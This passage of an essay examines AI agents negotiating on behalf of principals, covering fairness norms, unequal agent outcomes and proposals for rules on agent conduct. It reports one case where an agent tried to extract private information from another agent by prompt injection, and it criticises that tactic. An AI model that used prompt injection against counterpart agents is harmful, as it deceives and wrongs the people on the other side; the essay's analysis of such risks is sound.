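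An agent has to know what its principal wants, which is difficult in practice. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic is working on this and has asked law firms how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes. The company is also reportedly considering how often agents should check with their principals, and whether they should carry a signed document that states their instructions and the rules they must follow. Such a document would help Maya's agent only if someone had first asked her how she feels about sellers who are in a hurry.

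### The case for limits

The argument for limits starts from the fact that the people on the other side never agreed to the agent's instructions. A lawyer can fight for her client because the opponent usually has a lawyer too and a judge supervises them both. Agents in a market may have no judge to supervise them, and Project Deal showed how unequal they can be. If the weaker side can't tell that it has lost, its own agent is a poor safeguard of its interests.

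Some tactics are also wrong no matter who benefits. Realtid reports that in one of Vaccaro's negotiations, an agent tried to get private information from the other side's agent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the other agent reads. A principal who cared only about the price might be pleased. But she could not lawfully ask an employee to break into the seller's filing cabinet, and it is hard to see why she should be able to ask her agent to do the equivalent.

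Limits work best when they apply to everyone. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two selfish principals would both gain if each sent a considerate agent, but either could gain more by sending a selfish one. A rule that binds both agents removes this temptation. Voluntary restraint probably won't be enough. In a study by Bonnefon and colleagues (2016), cited by Niszczota and Antoniou, people agreed that a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver to save more lives, but didn't want to own such a car. People may feel the same about an agent that sometimes sides with the other party.

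The case for limits on an agent's conduct is stronger than the case for requiring fair prices. A fair-price rule requires the agent to know what a desk or a lamp is worth, and Xie's result shows how easily two agents can then block a trade that both principals want. Rules against lying, threats or prompt injection don't require that knowledge. The exploitation argument is also much weaker against limits on conduct, since a seller can't raise the price by claiming hardship if Maya's agent owes him only honesty. These limits are compatible with a good deal of loyalty to the principal.

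But they leave much of the problem unsolved. Maya's agent could offer $40 without lying, because the seller's own agent revealed how little he would accept. Whether it should depends on whether the market's norm against exploiting a seller's hurry applies to Maya. Her neighbours might have thought badly of her if she had made that offer in person, and her agent should at least tell her this before making it.

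Limits on conduct would not close the gap between strong and weak agents either, since nothing suggests that Opus got its better prices by cheating. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of agents could make inequality worse, and consider auctions as a fairer way to allocate resources. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) asks whether a person harmed by deals among many agents can reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm. The participant whose bike sold for $38 would first have to find out that it could have sold for $65.
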